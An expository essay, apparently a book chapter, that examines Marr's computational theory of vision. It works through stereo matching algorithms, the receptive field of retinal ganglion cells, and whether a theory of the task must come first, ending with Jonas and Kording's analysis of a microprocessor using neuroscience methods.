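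Even if every dot must have exactly one partner, there are still 24 ways to pair the four dots. People see L1 matched with R1, L2 with R2 and so on, as four dots side by side at the same distance. But the reverse pairing, L1 with R4, L2 with R3, L3 with R2 and L4 with R1, fits the two images just as well. Its disparities are 3, 1, −1 and −3 steps, so the dots would lie one behind another in a line leading away from the viewer. We never see this, but Marr points out that nothing in the images rules it out, so the information that excludes it must come from somewhere else.

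### Two facts and three rules

Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, took it from two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time. And matter forms cohesive objects, whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. In *Vision*, Marr turns these facts, together with the requirement that matched items could have the same physical cause, into three rules:

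- Compatibility: two items can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both. In a stereogram, black dots match only black dots.
- Uniqueness: an item in one image almost always matches at most one item in the other.
- Continuity: disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because the edges of objects take up only a small part of an image.

The rules apply to markings on surfaces, not to raw brightness. In Marr and Poggio's example of a goldfish in a bowl, the light at one point of the image may come from both the fish and the glass, so its brightness can't be assigned to a single place. A sharp change in brightness, however, usually comes from only one of them.

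In the row of four dots, the straight pairing and the reverse pairing both obey the first two rules, but only the straight pairing has a constant disparity. Continuity therefore favours what people see. But if the dots are evenly spaced, continuity doesn't rule out shifting the whole row by one step, so that L1 matches R2, L2 matches R3 and L3 matches R4. This solution is just as smooth, though it leaves two dots unmatched. To exclude it, one also has to prefer the solution with the most matches.

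The rules are more powerful when the dots are random. If a white surface has black dots at a random 10% of positions, then at the correct disparity every black dot lines up with its counterpart, and 10% of positions contain a match. At a wrong disparity, black dots line up only by chance, which happens at 10% of 10%, or 1%, of positions. In general, if the density of dots is ν, the fraction of positions with a match is ν at the correct disparity and ν² at a wrong one. Over a large enough patch of nearly constant disparity, the correct disparity therefore has clearly more matches than any other. Marr thought a density of about 2% was enough for the argument.

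Marr concluded that the three rules force a single solution, which must be the physically correct one. He extends this claim to any sufficiently detailed scene, provided that the features being matched are real surface markings, and calls this general version the fundamental assumption of stereopsis. He writes that isolating this assumption and showing that it is valid is "precisely what I mean by the computational theory". But his demonstration covers only a dotted surface whose depth changes slowly, and he admits leaving out various subtleties.

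### The cooperative algorithm of 1976

Marr and Poggio's first algorithm runs on a network with one cell for every possible match. A cell's value of 1 stands for a match that is still in the running, and 0 for one that is out. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Set a cell to 1 if the two dots it stands for are compatible, and to 0 otherwise.
2. For each cell, count the active cells nearby that have the same disparity. This support implements continuity.
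3. Count the active cells on the same two lines of sight, which stand for rival matches of the same left dot or the same right dot. Multiply this count by a constant and subtract it from the support. This implements uniqueness.
4. Add the cell's starting value. If the total exceeds a threshold, set the cell to 1, and otherwise to 0.
5. Update all the cells in this way again and again until they stop changing.

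In symbols, the update rule for the cell at position (x, y) with disparity d is

Cₙ₊₁(x, y, d) = σ[ Σ_S Cₙ − ε Σ_O Cₙ + C₀(x, y, d) ].

Cₙ is the state after n rounds, S is the set of supporting cells, O is the set of rivals, ε is the strength of inhibition, and σ is the threshold function.

The row of four dots has 16 cells, all starting at 1. In an example this small, we can let each cell receive support from every other cell of the same disparity, and set both ε and the threshold to ½. Every cell has six rivals, three for its left dot and three for its right dot, so it loses 3 and gains 1 for its starting value.

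| Disparity | Number of cells | Support for each | Total | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 or −1 | 6 | 2 | 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 or −2 | 4 | 1 | 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 3 or −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 | 0 |

Only the straight pairing survives, which is the one people see. In the next round, each of its four cells has three supporters and no active rivals, so its total rises to 4. Every other cell has two active rivals and no support, so its total is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 and it stays off. The network has therefore stopped changing.

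In a real stereogram, support comes from a small disc of neighbours, and the network takes longer. Marr and Poggio used a disc five cells across, an inhibition constant of 2, a threshold of 3 and seven layers of disparity. With half the positions filled, the network reached a stable and nearly correct solution after 14 rounds. It also worked at densities below 10%, though more slowly. With Günther Palm, they later proved that states that satisfy the uniqueness and continuity rules are stable, and that the network converges for a wide range of settings. They called the algorithm cooperative because purely local interactions produce order across the whole image.

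Marr thought rival algorithms showed what happens without a computational theory. Parvati Dev had published a network similar to his in 1975, but in hers each cell inhibits others that lie in the same direction from the viewer, where that direction is halfway between the two eyes' lines of sight. This amounts to a rule that a viewer can see only one surface in any direction, which is false because someone looking into a shallow lake sees both the top of the water and the bottom. Marr's version only requires that each visible marking lie on one or the other.

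A theory of the task can expose mistakes, but Marr's own survey contains a partial counterexample to the claim that the theory must come first. Julesz had proposed a model made of magnetic needles joined by springs. Each needle can point in only one direction at a time, which implements uniqueness, and the springs pull neighbouring needles into line, which implements continuity. Marr admits that this model comes closest to meeting his requirements, although Julesz hadn't set out the computational theory first.

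### Why Marr and Poggio replaced it

The network solved stereograms, but this didn't show that brains solve them in the same way. Marr's working paper of August 1976 left open whether the brain uses the cooperative algorithm or a simpler procedure that scans the scene. His 1976 article with Poggio suggested that how finely the brain's cells are tuned to disparity could settle the question. The cooperative network needs many layers of cells, each sharply tuned to a different disparity. If the brain had only three broad pools of cells, for near, far and roughly zero disparity, false targets would be far less of a problem, but the eyes would have to move to bring each surface into range. Marr and Poggio thought only physiology could give a clear-cut answer.

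*A computational theory of human stereo vision* (Marr and Poggio, 1979) gives several reasons to look for another algorithm. Without eye movements, people can fuse the two images only over a small range, about 6 to 18 minutes of arc in the studies it cites, and can see very little depth, whereas the cooperative network doesn't need eye movements. People can also fuse a stereogram when one of its images is badly out of focus, and some tolerate a 15% enlargement of one image. With suitable images, people can fuse the coarse detail while the fine detail remains in conflict, which suggests that the visual system matches coarse and fine detail separately.

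Whitman Richards found evidence for the three pools in people with defective stereo vision, who are blind to near disparities, far disparities or both, as if they lacked whole pools of cells. Recordings from single cells also supported the idea. Some cells were broadly tuned to near disparities, others were broadly tuned to far ones, and a third group was sharply tuned to disparities around zero.

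The finding that had inspired cooperative algorithms also turned out to be poor evidence for them. In 1967 Derek Fender and Julesz had cancelled the effects of eye movements and slowly pulled a fused pair of images apart. People continued to see one image up to a disparity of about 2 degrees. Once fusion broke, the experimenters had to bring the images back to within 6 to 14 minutes of arc before people could fuse them again. Cooperative networks show the same kind of dependence on their past state, called hysteresis. But Marr came to think that matching was unlikely to explain the effect in people, because they fused new images only at disparities below about 20 minutes. He thought a more likely explanation was a memory that holds the results of matching, which Fender and Julesz had also suggested.

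Marr adds an argument from speed that he calls "not compelling". A neuron needs at least 50 milliseconds to signal a quantity to within even one part in ten. The algorithm never needed fewer than four rounds, so it would take at least 200 milliseconds, which he thought was too slow.

This evidence concerned how the brain does the matching. It covered the range of disparities people can fuse, the separate treatment of coarse and fine detail, and the tuning of cells. None of it counted against the three rules, and Marr and Poggio could keep their computational theory partly because nobody had yet tested it.

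### The coarse-to-fine algorithm of 1979

The second algorithm avoids most false targets instead of eliminating them through competition. Blurring an image leaves fewer features to match, so one can search a wider range for a partner without meeting many wrong candidates. Marr and Poggio's algorithm starts with a blurred match and uses it to guide finer ones:

1. Filter both images at four levels of coarseness.
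2. In each filtered image, locate the zero-crossings, which roughly correspond to edges, and the ends of lines.
3. Match features of the same sign, such as two changes from dark to light, that also have roughly the same orientation. Search only over a range about as wide as the centre of the filter.
4. Use the coarse matches to turn the eyes inwards or outwards, which brings the finer filters into range.
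5. Store the matches in a memory that Marr and Poggio called the 2½-D sketch, a map of the depth and orientation of visible surfaces.

The search range in the third step is based on the probability of a false match. Let w be the width of the filter's centre. The chance of finding another zero-crossing of the same sign is about 5% within w of the correct match and about 50% within 2w. If the algorithm searches w/2 on either side, no candidate in the range can be more than w from the correct match, so at least 95% of matches are unambiguous. If it searches w on either side, about half are unambiguous. In most of the remaining cases there is one near and one far candidate, and the algorithm picks whichever agrees with neighbouring matches.

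The algorithm can also detect when it is searching at the wrong depth. With the wider search, nearly every zero-crossing has a candidate match if the surface is in range, but only about 70% do if it is not. This test relies on continuity because it must count matches over a patch of roughly constant depth.

Eric Grimson, Marr's student, turned the algorithm into a program. In one stereogram, the central square had a disparity of 12 pixels and the filters were 35, 17 and 9 pixels wide. The finest filter alone could not have covered the square's disparity, but the coarser ones brought it into range. Fewer than 0.1% of the final matches were wrong, and all the errors were at the square's border. The program also worked on natural images, which Marr says nobody had shown for any earlier algorithm modelled on human stereo vision.

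Some cooperation between matches remained. Julesz and Jih-Jie Chang had made a stereogram whose centre had many equally good matches, and found that a few unambiguous dots around the border could pull the whole centre towards one depth. The effect could spread inwards only if matches already chosen influenced their neighbours.

Marr and Poggio graded their predictions with stars, giving three to any whose failure would disprove the theory. One three-star prediction was that the largest disparity people can fuse without moving their eyes is about 12 minutes of arc in central vision, or possibly 20. This linked the width of the filters, which researchers can estimate using one eye, to the range of fusion, which requires two. The available measurements roughly agreed. If people turned out to fuse a much larger range, Marr and Poggio planned to bring back the cooperative algorithm inside each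 level of coarseness, so even the failure of this prediction would have left the three rules untouched.

### Transparent surfaces

Later experiments challenged the rules, most simply with transparent surfaces. If the dots in a stereogram are thoroughly mixed, half with one disparity and half with another, people can see two transparent sheets, one behind the other. This violates continuity, because disparity jumps back and forth between neighbouring dots all over the image, but it doesn't violate uniqueness, because each dot still has one partner.

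Marr's lake, his counterexample to Dev's version of uniqueness, has the same problem. Markings on the water and on the lake bed can be just as mixed up in the image. In 1985 K. Prazdny proposed a weaker rule, under which an irregular pattern of disparities may consist of several interlaced smooth surfaces. In his algorithm, matches with similar disparities support each other, but neighbours with different disparities do not inhibit each other. Prazdny's rule is still consistent with the physical fact that matter is cohesive, but it replaces the rule that Marr drew from that fact.

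Uniqueness has exceptions too. Oliver Braddick made stereograms in which each dot in one image could match two in the other, and people saw two planes. Marr says two real surfaces effectively cannot produce this arrangement, because every dot on the front surface would have to hide one behind it from the same eye. The 1979 algorithm also finds two planes, since it accepts any match that is unambiguous from either eye without checking it from the other. Marr inferred that the visual system assumes uniqueness and does not test whether it holds, and suggested that no such test evolved because the situation hardly ever arises.

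### What cells in the visual cortex do

Izumi Ohzawa, Greg DeAngelis and Ralph Freeman proposed the disparity energy model in 1990. *Stereo Vision, Models of* describes it as the most influential model of how cells in the primary visual cortex respond to disparity. In its simplest form, a cell compares a patch of each eye's image with a preferred pattern. Each comparison gives a number, L for the left eye and R for the right, which is positive if the patch resembles the pattern and negative if it resembles the pattern's photographic negative. The cell adds the two numbers and squares the result:

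(L + R)² = L² + R² + 2LR.

The full model combines several such units so that the response depends less on exactly where the pattern falls. The last term matters most because it is large when the two patches are alike, so the cell measures something close to the local correlation between the images. *The neurophysiology of stereoscopic vision* (Henriksen, 2017) notes that researchers largely regard this as the primary visual cortex's contribution to stereo vision. Marr had rejected matching by correlating raw brightness. The model avoids part of his objection by correlating filtered images, but it doesn't first pick out edges and pair them.

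Bruce Cumming and Andrew Parker tested the difference in 1997 with stereograms in which every black dot in one eye corresponded to a white dot in the other. Under the compatibility rule, these dots cannot match, and people see no consistent depth in dense stereograms of this kind. In the energy model, reversing the contrast in one eye changes the sign of R. If L and R are both 3, the response is 36, but it falls to 0 when R becomes −3. The cell should therefore respond least at the disparity it normally prefers. Cumming and Parker recorded from the primary visual cortex of awake monkeys and found many cells whose preferences reversed in this way, though usually less strongly than the model predicts.

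These cells respond to disparity even when people see no depth, so their activity alone cannot be the brain's solution to the matching problem. Marr and Poggio had predicted cells that signal a match between two edges of the same sign, and Marr thought that if the first cells in the cortex were sensitive to disparity, they must also detect zero-crossings. The result counts against this account of the cells, but the compatibility constraint still describes what people see.

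In 2007, Jenny Read and Cumming proposed a use for another puzzling feature of these cells. Some prefer a different pattern in each eye, such as a bright bar in the left and an edge in the right. A single marking on an ordinary surface rarely produces such a pair, so these cells respond best to scenes that almost never occur. Read and Cumming suggested that they help the brain reject false matches. At the correct disparity, both eyes receive nearly the same patch, and cells with the same preference in each eye respond most. At a false match, the patches differ, so some cell with mismatched preferences usually responds more, and the brain can reject that disparity. This algorithm is new, but it still depends on compatibility. It also assumes a form of continuity, because two whole patches can be alike only if depth is roughly constant across them.

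In 2017, Nuno Goncalves and Andrew Welchman trained a small neural network to classify pairs of patches from natural images as near or far, without giving it any matching rules. It developed units whose preferences differed between the two eyes, and its responses to contrast-reversed images resembled those of cortical cells. Goncalves and Welchman argued that searching for correct matches is not the best way to formulate the problem. Their network combines evidence for and against each possible depth, and features that do not match count as evidence against a depth.

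This challenges the top level of Marr's theory because it maps two images to the most probable depth rather than to a set of matches. But choosing between near and far is much easier than working out the depth of every point in a scene, so the network doesn't show that vision can do without matching altogether. It also learned from images of a world made mostly of smooth, cohesive surfaces, so its success may depend on the same physical facts that Marr and Poggio started from, even though nobody programmed them into it.

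Marr could answer these revisions by saying that the theory of stereo vision was not yet established when he listed it, since he left the adequacy of a theory to judgement. But if every correction proves that a theory was never established, his claim that an established theory never has to be done again cannot be proved wrong, and it does not help anyone decide whether to rely on a theory today. The claim is more plausible for the mathematics, because the formula relating disparity to distance will not need replacing, and neither will the comparison between ν and ν² for random dots on an opaque surface. Whether human vision solves the problem that this mathematics describes, however, is an empirical question, and transparent stereograms and recordings from monkeys have reopened it.

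## The argument that the theory of the task comes first

Marr and Poggio changed their stereo algorithm without changing their theory of the task, and Marr concluded from cases like this that the computational theory comes first. He states this claim in at least three ways, which need to be assessed separately.

### Needed, easier, or first

The boldest version of the argument is that nobody can understand a circuit without a theory of its task. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr writes of understanding perception from neurons alone that "it just cannot be done". He thinks that without an analysis of the task, we cannot really understand what all those neurons are for.

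Just before this, Marr makes the milder claim that one is likely to understand an algorithm "more readily" from the problem it solves than from the mechanism that carries it out. The two claims are quite different, although Marr connects them with the words "in a similar vein". If studying neurons alone could never succeed, it would be odd to recommend starting from the problem because it is quicker.

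Marr states the claim about the order of research most clearly in *In Defense of the Approach*, the last chapter of *Vision*, which he wrote as a conversation with an imaginary sceptic. He advises against relating ideas to neurons too soon. He says researchers should first make sure that their representations and algorithms are sensible, robust and supported by psychophysical evidence, and "then we can delve into the neurophysiology". He had made a similar point in 1977, when he said that one has to know exactly what algorithms are supposed to do before devising them.

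This order puts measurements of what people can see ahead of recordings from cells, but it does not put theory ahead of all data. Marr disliked theory that was not about a particular problem. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of Marr's *Vision*, Shimon Ullman quotes Marr's 1975 review of a book on the physics and mathematics of the nervous system. Marr complained that the book's contributors were looking for a general theory "before and actually instead of" tackling any particular problem.

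Marr also makes a much weaker claim, that the analysis of the task is "a necessary complement" to an understanding of neurons and programs, not a replacement for it. Something can be necessary without coming first. A crossword solver needs the clue to be sure of an answer, but can start from the letters that cross it. A theory of the task could also make the work easier without being necessary.

### The argument by premises

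Marr never sets out his argument step by step, but it relies on four premises:

1. A description of what cells do does not explain why they do it.
2. One mechanism can serve several functions, and several mechanisms can serve one function.
3. What a system computes depends more on the problem than on the hardware.
4. One can state the problem without studying the device.

The grandmother cell illustrates the difference between describing a cell and explaining it. If we found one, we would still not know why it exists. A physiologist could object that the example is unfair because it lets us record from the cell but not trace its outputs. If its fibres led to cells that produce a smile and a wave, we would have a fair idea of what it was for.

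But anyone who follows the fibres to the arm and concludes that the cell is for greeting people already knows what people do when they see their grandmothers. That knowledge is a small theory of the task. So the objection shows that such a theory may be easy to find, and that circuit data may suggest it, but not that it is unnecessary. Marr also grants physiologists more than his slogans imply. He accepts that wiring and interactions can explain *how* retinal cells behave, and says only that they can't explain why the cells' receptive fields have those shapes.

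The premise about mechanisms and functions explains why the gap is hard to close by starting from the mechanism. In Marr's model, the cerebellum was a memory that could store almost any set of patterns, so even a complete wiring diagram would not have revealed what it was for. He thought physiologists had been lucky with the brain, and wrote that someone who records from single elements in an ordinary computer is unlikely to discern what any of them is doing. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later tried this on a microprocessor.

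However, the premise that many mechanisms can serve one function is an equally good argument for studying circuits, because a theory of the function doesn't determine which mechanism the brain uses. Marr and Poggio had two algorithms for the same rules of stereo matching, and needed evidence about people and cells to choose between them. Marr could accept this, since he wanted explanations at every level, but it leaves him no reason to rank two complementary kinds of knowledge. Where a problem has only a Type 2 theory, the ranking even reverses. Marr wrote that if grammar is such a case, any important implications for the brain will probably come from details of how the processes are implemented.

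Marr says he ranks the levels because the computations behind perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware. His imaginary sceptic objects that if one theory of a process is far better than another, but networks of neurons can easily carry out only the worse one, then work on the better theory is wasted.

Marr replies that this has probably happened already. Berthold Horn had worked out equations that relate the shading in an image to the shape of the surface. A computer can solve them in simple cases, but Marr would not have been surprised if they were unreasonably difficult for neurons to solve. People are poor at judging shape from shading, perhaps because they rely on simple assumptions that are often false. So hardware can affect what a brain computes as well as how. Marr still thought Horn's analysis was probably indispensable background for discovering the "poor man's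 version" that people use. That is plausible, because a simplified method is easier to recognise if you know the full one. But this reply defends the claim that theory makes research easier while conceding part of the premise.

The remaining premise is that one can state the problem without studying the device. In 1977 Marr wrote that the theory of a computation depends only on the nature of the problem. This holds for a cash register, which people built for a known purpose. But researchers have to find out which problem a brain solves, and Marr's own theory of edge detection shows how much this can depend on data.

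Marr and Hildreth acknowledge in *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980) that findings about mammalian visual systems inspired the primal sketch, Marr's proposal for the first description that vision makes of an image. They could not develop the sketch into a detailed theory of early human vision until they had the 1979 theory of stereo vision, a mathematical theorem about zero-crossings, and measurements of "channels" in human vision, each tuned to detail of a certain size.

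Marr could say that where an idea comes from has nothing to do with what justifies it. Once the goal is clear, the rest of the theory may follow from mathematics without mentioning neurons. The premise then holds as a point about logic. But advice about the order of research is advice about where to look for ideas, so it matters where successful ones came from.

The claim that a theory is needed holds up best, provided that "understanding" means knowing what a circuit is for. The claim that a theory makes things easier holds as a rule of thumb, with exceptions when the task is obscure or has only a Type 2 theory. The premises do not imply that research should start with the theory. Whether that is good advice depends on how research has gone, and Pillow (2024) raises the objection that the advice was wrong.

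### Why a ganglion cell has a centre and a surround

Marr's favourite illustration was the retinal ganglion cell. On-centre cells have receptive fields with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, and off-centre cells have the reverse. Marr says that to understand why these fields are circular and why their regions have these shapes, we need to know a little about differential operators, band-pass channels and the uncertainty principle. *Theory of Edge Detection* uses all three in its argument.

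Brightness changes at many scales, from a hairline crack to the soft border of a shadow, and no single filter is best for all of them. Marr and Hildreth therefore blur the image by a chosen amount and look for the changes that remain. The blur must leave only a narrow range of spatial frequencies, so that the remaining changes are all at roughly one scale. It must also average only nearby points, because the things that change brightness, such as creases, marks and shadows, each have a definite place.

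These requirements conflict because the narrower a filter is in space, the wider it must be in frequency. The uncertainty principle, familiar from quantum physics, also applies to filters and sets a fixed minimum for the product of the two widths. Only the bell-shaped Gaussian reaches that minimum, so the blur should be a Gaussian.

The next step is to find the changes, which appear as zero-crossings in the second derivative. Taking this derivative in several directions would require a separate filter for each. The Laplacian is the only second-order derivative that is the same in every direction, so it needs just one. It locates the changes correctly if brightness varies roughly linearly along each edge. Combining the Laplacian with the Gaussian gives

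∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴)(1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²),

where r is the distance from the centre and σ is the width of the blur. The bracket is positive near the centre, zero where r is about 1.4σ, and negative further out. Apart from the overall sign, this describes an excitatory disc inside an inhibitory ring. A theorist who had never heard of ganglion cells could have arrived at their receptive field.

The numbers also fit fairly well. Since the 1960s, physiologists had described the cells' receptive fields as a narrow Gaussian minus a broad one. Marr and Hildreth calculated that this difference best approximates their filter when the broad Gaussian is about 1.6 times as wide as the narrow one. Hugh Wilson and James Bergen's experiments on human vision had given a ratio of 1.75 for the two finer channels. Marr also compared the filter's output for an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar with published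 recordings from X cells, the ganglion cells with sustained responses, and found very good qualitative agreement. One clear mismatch is that the filter gives zero for uniform brightness, while ganglion cells respond a little to diffuse light because their excitation and inhibition don't quite balance.

Marr and Hildreth then needed a mechanism to find the zero-crossings. If an on-centre cell and an adjacent off-centre cell are both active, the filtered image must cross zero somewhere between them. A cell that fires only when both are active can therefore detect the crossing, and one connected to a row of on-centre cells and a parallel row of off-centre cells can detect a short line of crossings at a particular orientation. They proposed that some simple cells in the visual cortex work this way.

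A zero-crossing is still not an edge, so the theory also requires comparing filters of different sizes. If crossings from at least two neighbouring sizes coincide, they probably have a single physical cause, such as a change in the surface or the lighting. This would explain why you see Abraham Lincoln in Leon Harmon's portrait, which consists of coarse grey blocks, only if you squint or blur the picture. According to Marr, the larger filters pick up the face all along, but the smaller filters' crossings at the borders of the blocks already account for what the larger ones detect.

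The later stages of the theory have had mixed support. *Zero-crossing detectors in primary visual cortex?* presents evidence of cortical receptive fields with a layout like the one zero-crossing analysis requires. But Ullman wrote in his foreword that many physiologists still treat the first visual area as a bank of oriented filters, and that a full understanding of its computations was almost as elusive as it had been thirty years earlier.

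Marr had also hoped that zero-crossings preserve all the information in the filtered image. Benjamin Logan had proved something like this for one-dimensional signals with a bandwidth of less than an octave, but Marr's filter is two-dimensional and has a bandwidth of about 1.25 octaves. According to *Wavelets*, Stéphane Mallat later stated the "Marr conjecture" in a precise form that yields a remarkably effective algorithm but is not generally correct. These problems don't undermine the derivation of the receptive field, which is the part Marr relied on when he argued that theory must come first.

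### Prediction and efficient coding

In the year *Vision* appeared, Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982) gave a different reason for the same receptive field. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so one can predict the brightness at a point from the points around it. A retina that subtracts this prediction sends only the error and doesn't waste its limited range of responses on the predictable part of the signal. On this view, known as predictive coding, the inhibitory surround supplies the prediction and the centre supplies the actual value.

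Meister (2004) gives the simplest version, in which the cell's response is the brightness at a point minus the average of its two neighbours: I₀ − ½(I₋₁ + I₁). Take again the row of receptors with brightness values of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, whose second differences are 0, 40, −40 and 0. At the four inner points, the prediction errors are 0, −20, 20 and 0. These are the second differences multiplied by −½, and this holds for any row, because

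I₀ − ½(I₋₁ + I₁) = −½(I₋₁ − 2I₀ + I₁).

So "finding a second derivative" and "removing what is predictable" are equally good descriptions of the cell's single calculation. A similar pair of descriptions applies to changes over time. Marr thought Y cells, the ganglion cells with brief responses, signal how fast the filtered image is changing. Meister notes that brightness in natural scenes is also correlated from one moment to the next, so a cell that signals changes over time also leaves out what is predictable.

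A related account starts from efficient coding, the hypothesis that neurons represent sensory information as concisely as possible. Manookin and Rieke (2023) explain it with the alphabet in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. If all 26 letters were equally common, a code would need at least 4.7 binary digits per letter on average. Since E is far more common than Z, giving E a shorter code can lower that minimum to 4.2. Similarly, a retina can save capacity by exploiting the statistics of natural images.

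In the early 1990s, Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich worked out what this implies for the retina. Because neighbouring points are so alike, an efficient filter should strengthen fine detail relative to coarse, which in good light again produces a centre and a surround. But in dim light the signals from individual receptors are very noisy, so the retina does better to average neighbouring signals than to subtract them, and the surround should fade.

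The formula for ∇²G has no term for the light level, so it doesn't predict this by itself, although Marr could have argued for more blurring in the dark. Barlow, Richard FitzHugh and Stephen Kuffler found in 1957 that the surround disappears after the cat's retina has adapted to darkness. Their finding gives some support to efficient coding over a fixed edge filter, and it came more than twenty years before Marr and Hildreth's paper and more than thirty before Atick and Redlich's analysis.

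In normal light, the accounts largely agree about what the cell computes and disagree about why. This supports Marr's premise that describing cells doesn't explain them, because decades of recording had left their purpose open. Building on this premise, he derived the receptive field from the needs of edge detection and found that it fitted the cells. The fit is evidence for the filter, but the rival accounts share that filter, so it does little to show that the cells are there to help find edges. By the time he wrote *Vision*, Marr had already abandoned one account of what retinal neurons are for, his 1974 proposal that they separate changes in surface reflectance from changes in lighting.

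Theories of the task are therefore underdetermined too. Sometimes this is harmless, because several can be true at once. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that their account satisfies Barlow's earlier hypothesis of redundancy reduction, and that under certain conditions it is equivalent to deblurring the image. The same filter could save capacity in the optic nerve and help the cortex find edges. In that case it would be a mistake to look for a single reason why the cells have surrounds.

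Where the theories do compete, choosing between them requires facts about the device. Druckmann, Hu and Chklovskii describe predictive coding as a response to a bottleneck, since many receptors have to send their information through far fewer output neurons. If the optic nerve had unlimited capacity, removing redundancy in the retina would have little benefit, but finding edges would be just as useful. A theorist can include the bottleneck in the statement of the problem, but only someone who has looked at the retina's wiring will know to do so.

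Even the word "prediction" covers two theories. Manookin and Rieke note that classical information theory gives every bit equal value, whereas an animal has most use for information about what will happen next. Both views imply that a retina can largely ignore an object that stays still, but they differ over a ball rolling at a steady speed. A code that removes redundancy should leave out the ball's next position because it is predictable, while a code designed for the future should keep the ball's motion because it tells the animal where the ball will be. Manookin and Rieke argue that the two approaches are complementary and often apply to different parts of the visual input, but they acknowledge that the approaches can have opposite implications for neurons.

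Marr was right that we need some theory of what the signal is for, but his suggestion that it must be his own theory is mistaken. Someone who knew about prediction and noise but nothing about the uncertainty principle could also explain why the cell has a centre and a surround.

### Birds, feathers and aerodynamics

In his best-known argument, Marr compares a researcher who hopes to explain perception from neurons alone with one who examines nothing but feathers to find out how birds fly. One has to understand aerodynamics, and "only then" do feathers and the shapes of wings make sense. This is persuasive as a claim about understanding, but it fits the history of flight rather badly if read as a claim about the order of research.

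In 1809 the English engineer George Cayley wrote that the problem of building a flying machine was to make a surface support a given weight by applying power against the resistance of the air. This statement separated lift from propulsion, which flapping wings combine, and it comes close to a computational theory in Marr's sense. But Cayley also studied birds closely, and used the weight and wing area of the rook to estimate how much surface a machine would need.

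Otto Lilienthal, who wrote *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* (1889), watched storks, measured the forces on curved and flat surfaces, and found that a gently curved wing, like a bird's, lifts much better than a flat one. Wilbur Wright thought buzzards regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and he and his brother Orville steered their gliders by twisting the wings. When the gliders produced less lift than they had calculated, the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. They flew under power in December 1903.

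Mathematicians had equations for the flow of an ideal fluid from the 1750s, but these implied that a body moving steadily through such a fluid meets no resistance. Between 1902 and 1906, Martin Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky developed the theory that relates a wing's lift to the circulation of air around it. This mathematical explanation of lift came too late for the Wrights to use in designing the first aeroplane. They relied instead on a clear statement of the task, observations of birds, and many measurements.

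The history of flight better supports Marr's claim that theory makes a mechanism easier to understand. Orville Wright later compared learning the secret of flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician, because once you know the trick, you see things you missed when you didn't know what to look for. It is also true that no one made much progress by studying only feathers. Lilienthal and the Wrights watched whole birds in the air, which is closer to psychophysics than to recording from single cells.

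The comparison also leaves out the hardest part of Marr's problem, which is working out what a cell is for. Feathers keep a bird warm and attract mates as well as helping it fly, so aerodynamics explains the long wing feathers much better than it explains down. But anyone who studied wings could see that birds fly with them, whereas watching a ganglion cell doesn't show whether it is finding edges or saving space in the optic nerve.

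## Systems whose wiring is completely known

Marr's view implies that recordings would not reveal a system's purpose even if someone knew every part and connection and could record from all the parts at once. Physiologists usually record from a small fraction of the cells in a circuit and know only some of the connections. This lack of data may be the only reason that recordings from ganglion cells leave the cells' purpose open.

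### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to such a system, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. They wanted to challenge the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data, but in effect they also tested Marr's remark about recording from an ordinary computer.

The 6502 ran the Apple I computer, and an almost identical chip ran the Atari VCS games console. A team called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). The resulting connectome is accurate enough for a simulated chip to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours. They simulated ten seconds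 of each, without a player, and could read the state of every transistor at every moment.

Researchers can check an explanation of a chip against its known design, which they can't do for a brain. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The adder that does this consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped their methods would lead towards a description like this.

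### What each method found

They began with the wiring, using an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections. It sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into types, one of which contained the transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next. That distinction is real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not reveal how the processor works.

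Jonas and Kording next disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Just under half of these lesions made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call those in the last group *Donkey Kong* cells or *Space Invaders* cells, as a researcher might if they were parts of a brain.

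Brown (2014) anticipated this result with a story in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, and finds that those with faulty displays all have damage to the video card. She rightly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she learns very little from this about how a computer works.

Tuning curves were more misleading. A tuning curve shows how a cell's firing rate varies with some quantity, such as the orientation of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted every transistor's rate against the brightness of the pixel that the console had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they present is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity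 and the picture differed between stages of the game.

Pairs of transistors were only very weakly correlated, which suggests that the transistors act independently. But the patterns across 64 transistors were quite unlike what independent parts would produce. The chip produces this combination with very simple interactions, yet neuroscientists who have found it in real neurons often assume that it reveals something about how the neurons interact.

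Averaging the activity over whole regions of the chip gave signals that looked much like brain recordings, including rhythms that differed from region to region, though these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tested whether the past activity of one region helped to predict the future activity of another, a method called Granger causality. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results. But for *Pitfall* it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

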